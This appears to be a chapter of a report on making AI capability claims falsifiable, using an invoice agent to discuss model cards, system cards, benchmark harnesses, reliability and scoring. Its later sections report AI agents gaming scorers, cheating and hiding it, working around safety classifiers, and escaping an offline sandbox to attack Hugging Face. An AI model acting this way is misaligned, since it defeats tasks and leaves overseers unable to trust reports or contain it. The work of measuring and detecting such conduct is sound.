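The results section is a poor place for a capability claim because it reports only what happened in past tests. "The agent reconciled 47 of 50 test months" is false only if the test went differently. It would still be true if the agent failed every month for a year at a customer's firm.

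Reports of single achievements work the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the company's models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form that a computer can check. There is little to dispute about the proof itself, but the announcement would still be true if the next proof of similar length took 300 hours.

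The "decision thresholds" prompt under "Metrics" covers the score above which a classifier gives a positive answer, which was 0.5 for the smile detector. Mitchell and colleagues included no prompt for how bad a result would have to be to show that the card was wrong.

Two other prompts, both under "Factors", are still useful for agents despite their age. The developer lists the conditions that could plausibly change performance, then lists the ones actually tested, and explains any difference. For the invoice agent, the explanation might be "scan quality matters, but we tested only clean scans". An honest explanation is more useful to a bookkeeper than an extra decimal place on the success rate.

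The other prompt is for results on combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues justify it with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men in its factories. The judges reasoned that it could not be discriminating, since it hired both women and Black people.

If all eight combinations are equally common, the agent that fails on every French scan in euros and does everything else perfectly succeeds in 75% of French months, 75% of months with scans and 75% of months in euros. A table of French scans that groups both currencies together shows 50%. Only the full breakdown shows the 0% success rate on French scans in euros. Splitting the results makes each figure less certain, so the format also includes confidence intervals. If the agent gets all six months right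 in one combination, its true success rate there could still be as low as 54% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### From two pages to more than two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues designed their card for models that do one task. Laboratories now publish a system card with each major release, which is a longer report on the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks some risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and blocks less. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, and the walkthrough in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the same chapter order, from catastrophic risk to cybersecurity, safeguards and agent safety.

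About 150 pages of the September card cover catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, safeguards, and the model's alignment and welfare. Roughly 40 pages cover capabilities in the ordinary sense, organized mostly by test. The chapter "Capabilities on Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Bookkeeping is not a tracked category, understandably, since nobody expects bookkeeping errors to cause a catastrophe.

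Regulation probably reinforces this emphasis. Anthropic says it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. Systemic risk is a sensible focus for regulators, but assessing it does little to help a buyer judge whether the product does its job.

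Part of the original format also dropped out as it grew. The contents list of Anthropic's card has no heading for intended or out-of-scope uses, though it has one for the company's usage policy, which covers prohibited uses. Mitchell and colleagues had in mind exclusions such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one. That exclusion warns users that the model will do the work badly, which is a matter of ability rather than permission.

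The "system" in a system card also covers less than a whole agent. For example, a firm that builds an invoice product on Claude adds its own harness, and no laboratory can test that harness before the firm has written it.

### Four statements from one system card

Two short sentences in the introduction to the Fable and Mythos 5.1 card show how widely claims can differ in falsifiability. Anthropic writes that "Claude outputs text only", which a single picture from the model would refute. It also writes that output quality varies by language, which almost no result could contradict. The second sentence gives a firm in Lille no information about French, though scores on multilingual tests appear nearly 190 pages later. The capability statements in the executive summary are harder to falsify than the first claim but easier than the second.

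One claim is that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 outperform Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "on most of these evaluations", meaning the tests in the capabilities chapter. This is a good claim because it names the models being compared and a finite set of tests, and it would be false if the older models did as well or better on half of them. The wording leaves open whether a lead smaller than the margin of error counts as outperforming. The claim also covers only tests that Anthropic selected, so a reader who remembers it as "better at most work" is claiming more than Anthropic did.

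The summary also includes the claim that, on coding tests for agents, the new model matches or exceeds Fable 5 at "roughly half the cost per task". Anyone with access to both models and the tests could check this by running them and comparing the costs. The claim would be false if the new model cost 90% as much, but at 60%, people could disagree about whether that was "roughly half". It is also unclear whether the saving has to appear on every coding test or only on average. The wording "at most 55% of the cost, averaged over the following tests" would settle both points.

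On research, Anthropic judges the model to be "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". A model that matched the staff would refute this claim. But the claim specifies neither the work nor the margin, and it compares the model with Anthropic's own employees, whom an outsider cannot easily recruit for a test. Anthropic supports the judgement with internal measurements and with tests by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, whose findings it describes as consistent with its own. These results are real evidence, but a critic still cannot tell which result would oblige Anthropic to withdraw the claim.

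The most serious of the four is about weapons. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which the model would functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The CB-2 judgement is a "cannot" claim, so one clear success would refute it. Nobody should actually try to develop such a weapon as a test, so the company relies on proxies, including tests of RNA design and of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble. Critics can challenge the claim only by showing that the model equals rare experts on these proxies or that the proxies measure the wrong thing. Anthropic candidly adds that it holds the judgement "with some uncertainty", but a probability would be easier to hold the company to.

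A statement can be specific and still be impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The rate is precise and has a denominator, but outsiders can't check it, however precisely it is reported, because only Anthropic has the logs.

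OpenAI ran into a related difficulty with a biology test called Bio-Probe. In a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI says it collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. The test is fair because the model cannot have read the results, but keeping them secret also prevents outsiders from repeating it.

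Developers have mostly had to correct mundane, specific statements, because a claim like "output quality varies by language" is too vague to need correcting. In the change log of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It had written that it trained the model only on the public training questions, but it had also used public test questions. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a restricted set that it had not trained on. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and changed the setting at which the model had done best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort".

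### Agents that come without a card

Frontier laboratories document their models at length, but most agents on the market come with much less documentation. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what the developers of 30 prominent general-purpose agents had made public by the end of 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, from price to emergency stops, and found something to enter in 1,123 of the 1,350 fields, or 83%.

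The missing information was concentrated in the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 were empty. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 agents the researchers found no information on third-party testing. Only nine agents had reported scores on capability benchmarks. Four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

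An empty field means the researchers found no public information. A company may have run tests and kept the results private, or shown them only to customers under contract. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments. The researchers did not test the agents themselves, and the entries are a year old, so some will be out of date. Still, a poor search is unlikely to explain the pattern of empty fields, because the same search filled most of the others.

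How much developers disclose also doesn't match how risky their agents are. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks on the web, is among the most autonomous agents in the index, and users have little chance to intervene once it starts. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, no third-party testing and no benchmark results. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that a security firm ran a penetration test on its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the findings, so readers can't check the claim.

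Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most of their developers could cite the system card for the underlying model. But that card would leave out the harness, and with a product like HubSpot's Breeze, as Staufer and colleagues explain, the business customer configures the agent that runs. It is not obvious who should write the card for such an agent, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. The least bad option is probably for whoever makes the capability claim to document the configuration it covers. If HubSpot advertises a success rate, it should publish the template and settings that produced it, and the claim no longer applies if a customer changes them.

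### A card entry for the invoice agent

The developer of the invoice agent sells a finished product, so it can write its own card. An entry might read as follows, with invented results:

> This card covers only version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship. The agent is intended to reconcile one calendar month of supplier invoices for a firm with fewer than 20 employees, within our declared domain. Handwritten invoices, currencies other than pounds and euros, months with more than 150 invoices or 400 bank transactions, and making payments are out of scope. The agent succeeds if, in one attempt, it pairs every paid invoice with the right payment and lists every exception and no false ones. A run that stops early is a failure. We tested the agent on 400 months from 400 firms, 50 for each of the eight combinations of language, file type and currency, and used none of these months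 to train the model or adjust the harness. It succeeded in 377 of the 400 months. Its best result was 50 of 50, on English digital PDFs in pounds, and its worst was 45 of 50 (95% interval: 78% to 97%), on French scans in euros. Known failures involve two invoices for the same amount from one supplier, and credit notes that cover several invoices. We did not test firms with more than one bank account, but our claim includes them. We claim that the agent succeeds in at least 90% of months in every combination. This claim is false if an outsider draws 50 fresh months from each combination and the agent fails on 12 or more in any one of them.

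The cut-off has risen from ten failures to 12 because the outsider now makes eight checks. With a cut-off of ten, an agent that truly succeeded 90% of the time in every combination would have about an 18% chance of failing at least one check by bad luck. A cut-off of 12 brings that chance back to about 2.5%, but it also makes each check less likely to detect a weak agent. An agent that succeeds on only 80% of French scans in euros fails that check 29% of the time, compared with 56% under the lower cut-off, though an agent that fails on all of them still has no chance of passing.

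Without its last paragraph, the entry would still be a good model card, better than most. It would be specific, and an outsider could repeat the test on new months. But each sentence would report an intention or a past event, so the developer could keep the card unchanged through any number of bad results. The developer could also advertise the agent in terms that the card doesn't support. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Elsewhere on the page, it describes the model as handling the most demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment", which the score neither supports nor contradicts. OpenAI's page for its next release, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has the headline "A new standard for professional work" but names no standard that the models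 could fall below.

Defenders of documentation can fairly reply that the fault lies in the card's fields, and that a card could have a compulsory field for the threshold. System cards already use thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has separate headings for its tests of "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper Sol below that level. A laboratory that can state a threshold for helping to make weapons can also state one for reconciling invoices, which is much easier to measure.

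Somebody would have to make the threshold field compulsory, or at least normal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on a common format. It published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), on 30 July 2026. The draft offers templates for documenting datasets and models, and NIST took comments until 16 September (American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). After further rounds, NIST plans to submit the text to a standards body as a proposal for a voluntary standard. A template for models is a start, but a card for the invoice agent also has to describe the harness. If the threshold field is voluntary, a developer with a weak product can leave it blank, although readers could learn something from a blank beside a competitor's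 "at least 90%".

A developer who fills in the field may still not accept the result. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they wanted outside audits alongside it. Honest developers can also have trouble settling what a result means. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, in a variant without safeguards, could run political influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

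Both reasons may be sound, and Anthropic deserves credit for printing them next to the score. But it knew before running the test that the targets were simulated. If simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, the threshold could never have produced a clear result on that test, and Anthropic should have said so when it set the threshold. The developer of the invoice agent can avoid this problem by listing on the card the defects that void a check, such as an error in the answer key, and accepting the result in every other case.

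## Reporting scores on shared tests

The results on the invoice agent's card come from 400 months that its developer collected. A rival could publish a higher success rate from 400 easier months, and a bookkeeper comparing the two cards could not tell which agent was better. A benchmark addresses this by giving every system the same tasks and scoring rule.

### The case for a common test

Other people can check a claim like "our agent scores 94% on benchmark B" by repeating the test. The seller did not choose the tasks and does not define success, so it can't excuse a bad result by saying that "handles" only meant producing a first draft. Because competitors' agents take the same test, customers can compare scores and competitors have a reason to check the figure.

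ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles that ordinary people can solve, shows how much of this is achievable. It publishes its testing code and each model's settings. For its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of what the model did on each task. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The entries since June 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results* cover models from 14 developers in a single table.

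A shared procedure also narrows disagreements to specifics that can be tested, which a customer and a developer arguing about the word "handles" don't have. ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI ran the model through its own API with two extra settings. One kept the model's reasoning from step to step, where the official harness had discarded it after each action. The other summarised old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI said that with those settings its model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two sides still disagreed about which score was fair, but only because of two settings that anyone could switch on and off.

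### Seven parts of a score

A benchmark score looks like a property of a model, but it depends on at least seven choices.

| Part | How it can change the score | ARC Prize's choice for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | Easier tasks, or tasks seen in training, raise it | Tests leading models on a "semi-private" set; a separate public set is harder |
| Harness | Memory, instructions and retries help or hinder the model | Two harnesses, with separate results |
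| Tools and internet access | Tools can do part of the work, and a search can turn up answers | No code execution or web search by default |
| Compute | More reasoning per task may solve more tasks | Several levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each |
| Attempts | The best of several tries beats a single try | One run per setting |
| Scorer | It may count only completion, or also how the system got there | Takes account of the number of actions; unfinished tasks count as wrong |
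| Averaging | One figure can hide tasks on which the system always fails | One percentage, with replays of individual tasks |

A public task set lets anyone repeat the test, but developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. ARC Prize keeps its main set unpublished and requires the companies whose models it tests not to retain the data. It calls the set "semi-private" because the tasks still pass through those companies' servers and some may leak. It also publishes new versions of its tests roughly every year.

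Written policies don't always show what happened in a particular run, either. ARC Prize's policy limits a run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra that cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize prints the costs beside the scores, but a reader who knew only the policy would have the wrong figure for one of the seven parts.

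### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at six levels of reasoning effort on each of two harnesses. Those 12 runs are the clearest evidence that a capability claim should name the harness. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

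Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. On games it solved with both, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

The settings behind a score can also interact. On the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort to 62.7% at "max". On the Provider Adapter, all six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of that difference. Chance may also have raised the two headline scores slightly, because each is the best of six.

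The same thing happened two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize lists its score as 100.00%, dated 17 November, without naming the harness, which was the one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted that month. Mowshowitz also gives 79% on the Standard harness for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which ARC Prize lists at 97.72%. OpenAI's model is therefore ahead in the list and Anthropic's is ahead on the Standard harness, so nobody can say which model is best on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the harness.

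The same list can mislead readers about progress. One column shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but only the first score is from ARC Prize's official harness. The closer comparison is 7.78% with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in eight weeks.

OpenAI is right about the general point that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, makes the comparison fair. That also seems right, although a common set-up can accidentally favour one side. One dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features available for Claude.

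*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how a system produces its output from how evaluators score it. Scoring should always be the same for everyone. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and the Network wants evaluators to record each change they make for this purpose and its effect on the results.

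On this view, a developer who claims that its model is better than a competitor's should test with the Standard harness or an equally neutral one, but a developer who claims that its product can do a task should test the product as customers receive it. The invoice agent's score therefore has to come from version 3.1 with its shipped harness, even if a better one exists in the laboratory.

### Qualified claims

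In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes voluntary practices in three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guide, published in July, still cites the draft.

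The last of its practices, numbered 3.3, is to report "qualified claims". Executive Gov, a news site for federal contractors, says the draft calls for estimates of uncertainty and warns against generalising too far. For Astra, the unqualified claim "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" would become "99.9% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, in one run at high reasoning effort, on the Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000".

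The qualified version is longer and less exciting, but it is falsifiable and harder to inflate. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize regards Astra's results as a major milestone, but it said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations.

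Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to require that nobody present a single run as proof of a reliable capability, or assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable. It also asks that claims state whether a person will review the agent's work. This matters because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to a bookkeeper who checks its work but a poor replacement for the bookkeeper.

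### Accuracy on these tasks, or on tasks like them

A qualified claim must also make clear which tasks the percentage covers. In the companion report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the items in the test, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the potential items similar to those.

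The best estimate of both is often the same number, the share of items that the system got right. What differs is the uncertainty. Suppose a test has $n$ tasks, the agent runs each task $K$ times, and $p_i$ is its chance of success on task $i$. With a bar for the average over tasks, the variance of the estimate is

$$V_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}, \qquad V_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{nK}.$$

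The first expression covers only chance variation within runs. The second also includes variation from the choice of tasks in the test, and running the same tasks more times does not reduce that part.

Suppose two agents both average 90% on a test of 100 months of invoices. The steady agent reconciles the same 90 months every time and fails the same ten. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of reconciling each month. A single run gives the steady agent's benchmark accuracy exactly, because every run scores 90%. As an estimate of its accuracy on other months like these, however, that 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 85% or 95%. Running the same 100 months ten times leaves that error at 3 points, but reduces the erratic agent's error to about 1 point. A developer who wants a more precise estimate for the steady agent needs to test it on more months.

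Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks and showed how to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. This method gives narrower margins of error than a plain average but requires more assumptions. When they allow for the choice of questions, some pairs of models that differ clearly on a benchmark do not differ clearly in generalized accuracy. A developer who claims to have beaten a rival by two points may therefore be right about the test but have no good evidence that its model is better beyond that test.

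Even generalized accuracy covers only tasks similar to those in the benchmark. A margin of error does not show whether a score predicts performance on other work.

### What the average hides

Suppose a bookkeeper gives the steady agent and the erratic agent each month's invoices eight times. The steady agent gets all eight runs right for 90% of months, while the erratic agent does so for only 43%, since $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Every other agent with an average of 90% falls between those figures, and the average alone doesn't show where.

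Real models differ in this way too. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set involved reading small tables about penguins, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given penguin question than on any given logic question, but their results varied more from one penguin question to another.

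Steadiness is usually useful because people can plan around a fixed weakness. If the agent always fails on credit notes, the bookkeeper can do those by hand. With the erratic agent, the bookkeeper has to check the work every month. A firm that receives credit notes every month might still prefer the erratic agent, because it would succeed most of the time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the most thorough attempt to measure these differences in agents. They borrowed four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defined 12 metrics for them:

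- consistency: whether the agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes with reworded requests, faulty tools and changes in data formats
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results

To calculate the metric for consistent outcomes, the researchers find the share of runs that succeeded on each task, $\hat p$, compute $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, and average the results over tasks. The result for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent has a true value of 0.64, but it would average about 0.71 in a test with five runs per task, because a few runs can look more uniform than the agent is.

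The first version of the study covered 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, and a later version covers 15 models. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each request, made its tools fail with 20% probability, changed the format of its data, and asked it afterwards how confident it was.

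Researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across models released over 24 months. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. For the invoice agent, that would mean coping with a failed bank login but doing worse when the owner wrote "check" instead of "reconcile".

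Newer models' stated confidence did match their average success rate better, and they broke fewer rules. But they did not consistently get better at telling which tasks they had failed, and on GAIA some of the latest models were worse at it. This matters for an agent that is supposed to set aside invoices it can't handle. On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, which is a concern for bookkeeping.

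The study acknowledges its limits. It uses two benchmarks and one harness for each, and a language model judges the safety violations. The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so different weights would give a different trend. The score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters.

Rabanser and colleagues also describe reliability as independent of capability, which goes too far. Outcomes must become consistent as accuracy on a test approaches 100%. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must have a consistency score of at least 0.96, whereas at 90% the score could be as low as 0.64. The gap they found therefore applies to tasks that models solve often but not nearly always, and it may close on any given benchmark as models master it. The gap still matters for a developer selling an agent with a 90% success rate.

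The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and adding them did not overturn the original finding. But the study includes no model from the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 families, so it can't establish how reliable the strongest current agents are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026) adopts the study's four aspects. For agents that act on the outside world or keep memories, it adds recoverability (roughly, whether a system can recover from its errors) and governability (roughly, whether people can keep control of it). It also recommends measuring the whole course of a task, since an agent may do damage on the way to a correct result.

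A developer that runs each task five times can easily show how consistently the agent performs by reporting, next to the average, how many tasks it solved in all five runs and how many it never solved. ARC Prize doesn't do this for its main scores, which come from single runs. That is understandable given what those runs cost.

### When the scorer is wrong

All of these figures depend on correct scoring. τ-bench originally had 50 tasks about airline bookings. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them in 2025, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. When the reliability study dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. Their confidence also matched their results significantly better, because the faulty key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong.

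A scorer can also give an agent credit for work it hasn't done. Suppose a test of invoice agents compares only the list of exceptions with the answer key, and 30% of the test months have no exceptions. A program that ignores the invoices and returns an empty list would score 30%. Anyone who publishes a benchmark for agents should also publish the score of such a program, which takes a few minutes to run. The International Network refers evaluators who are designing agent tests to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that contains the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The Network also recommends comparing any automatic scorer with human judgements on a representative sample.

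Capable agents find weaknesses in a scorer on their own. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent passes a task's checks but defeats the task's purpose. For example, if the scorer for a bookkeeping task checks that the totals agree, an agent can add a line called "rounding difference" for whatever amount is missing.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example: an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted one that another team was still using. The rates for seven of the 20 models were:

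| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are benchmark scores too, and need the same care as any others. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Nobody should subtract these rates from scores on another benchmark, because it may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. Still, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for these problems to explain. If two agents score 90% on a test with a weak scorer, and one of them cheats in half its runs elsewhere, a buyer has good reason to trust that agent's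 score less.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cheating can also make the reported test conditions false. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke out of a test environment that was meant to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A report based on the intended setup would have wrongly stated that the agents worked alone and without internet access. Evaluators therefore have to confirm such conditions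 from the records of the runs.

One promising way to detect cheating is to plant loopholes in the test on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of coding and command-line tasks. A program can detect when an agent uses a planted loophole, without relying on a person or another model to notice. It can't catch an agent that finds a loophole nobody planted, so somebody still has to read a sample of the runs.

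### The invoice claim as a score

No shared test for the invoice agent has come up so far, so suppose that an accountants' association publishes one called MonthEnd. The developer's claim, again with invented results, could then read:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with the model and harness we ship, scores 93.7% (1,874 of 2,000 runs) on MonthEnd 2.0, a private set of 400 months from 400 firms. The association ran each month five times, from a fresh start, at the settings customers get by default. The agent had the test's invoice folder and bank feed, no internet access, and at most 20 minutes and $2 of computing per run. A run succeeds if the agent pairs every paid invoice with the right payment and lists all exceptions and no false ones. Runs that stop early or exceed a limit count as failures. The agent got all five runs right for 350 months and all five wrong for 12. A program that returns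 an empty list scores 0%. The association read the records of 100 successful runs, drawn at random, and found no cheating. This claim is false if the association repeats the procedure with version 3.1 and the score is below 92.5%.

The claim is very specific and covers all seven parts of a score. The results for repeated runs show that the agent is closer to the steady type than the erratic one. The 100 records checked showed no cheating, but it could still occur in up to about 3% of successful runs.

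It is also *testable*, more so than the claim on the model card, because the procedure already exists and a rival can follow it too. Two honest rounds of 2,000 runs would rarely differ by more than about a point, so a score below 92.5% would be hard to blame on luck. The weakness is that only the association can run the test, because the months are kept private. Outsiders often can't reproduce published scores, sometimes because a developer has left out the details they need.

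The claim is not *hard to stretch*. The margin of error is about 0.7 points either way for the 400 months in the test, and about 2 points for other months like them. A developer who treated the 2,000 runs as 2,000 separate months would get 1.1 points, which is wrong for both. A customer will probably read 93.7% as a promise about their own invoices, for which the claim gives no margin.

A shared test may also include cases outside the agent's declared domain. If some MonthEnd firms receive invoices in dollars, the agent will set those invoices aside, as declared, and the scorer will mark the month as a failure. A rival that guesses at the exchange rate might score higher. The developer can ask the association for a second score on only the months inside the domain, provided the association labels the months and the developer names the subset before seeing any results.

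No number of failures at the firm in Lille would contradict the score or the test results on the card. The firm can use the score to choose between this agent and a rival, but it still needs the promise of 90% on fresh months from the declared domain to hold the developer to anything about the firm's own books.

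## Fixing the verdict rule and the records in advance

The domain declaration, the model card and the benchmark score each became refutable only when the developer added a sentence stating which result would make the claim false. This is the best argument for the view, which comes from auditing, that the format of a claim matters less than an agreement, made before anyone looks at the results, on what would count against the claim and which records would show it. A good capability claim can be as short as one line on a product page, but it needs such an agreement, which even a 200-page system card can't replace.

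The agreement has to cover records because people can accept a decision rule and still dispute the count. Suppose ten failures in 50 months would refute the claim, and customers report ten. The developer could reply that the bookkeepers made the mistakes in three of those months, that someone added invoices to a folder after the agent had finished, or that the agent logged a successful run. The rule can't settle this dispute unless the parties agreed in advance whose record determines whether a month succeeded.

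### Verifiable claims and the auditor's preconditions

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. They wrote that developers' claims are often too vague to assess with the limited public information. Their remedies included third-party auditing and audit trails, which are records of how a developer built and deployed a system. They were mainly concerned with safety, security, fairness and privacy, but the definition fits capability claims equally well. The definition does not require developers to name the evidence beforehand.

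In an assurance engagement, an accounting practitioner examines a statement that someone else is responsible for, such as a company's report on its environmental programmes, and gives a conclusion for the people who will rely on it. Before accepting such work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires the practitioner to determine that the criteria for judging the statement are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the intended users will be able to see them. "Reliable" means that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify as criteria, so "handles your small firm's invoices" would fail before any evidence was examined.

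The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If a condition is not met and cannot be corrected, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. After work begins, the practitioner may not agree to change the terms without a reasonable justification, and even then may not disregard evidence gathered before the change. Under these rules, the developer could not use most of its excuses for March.

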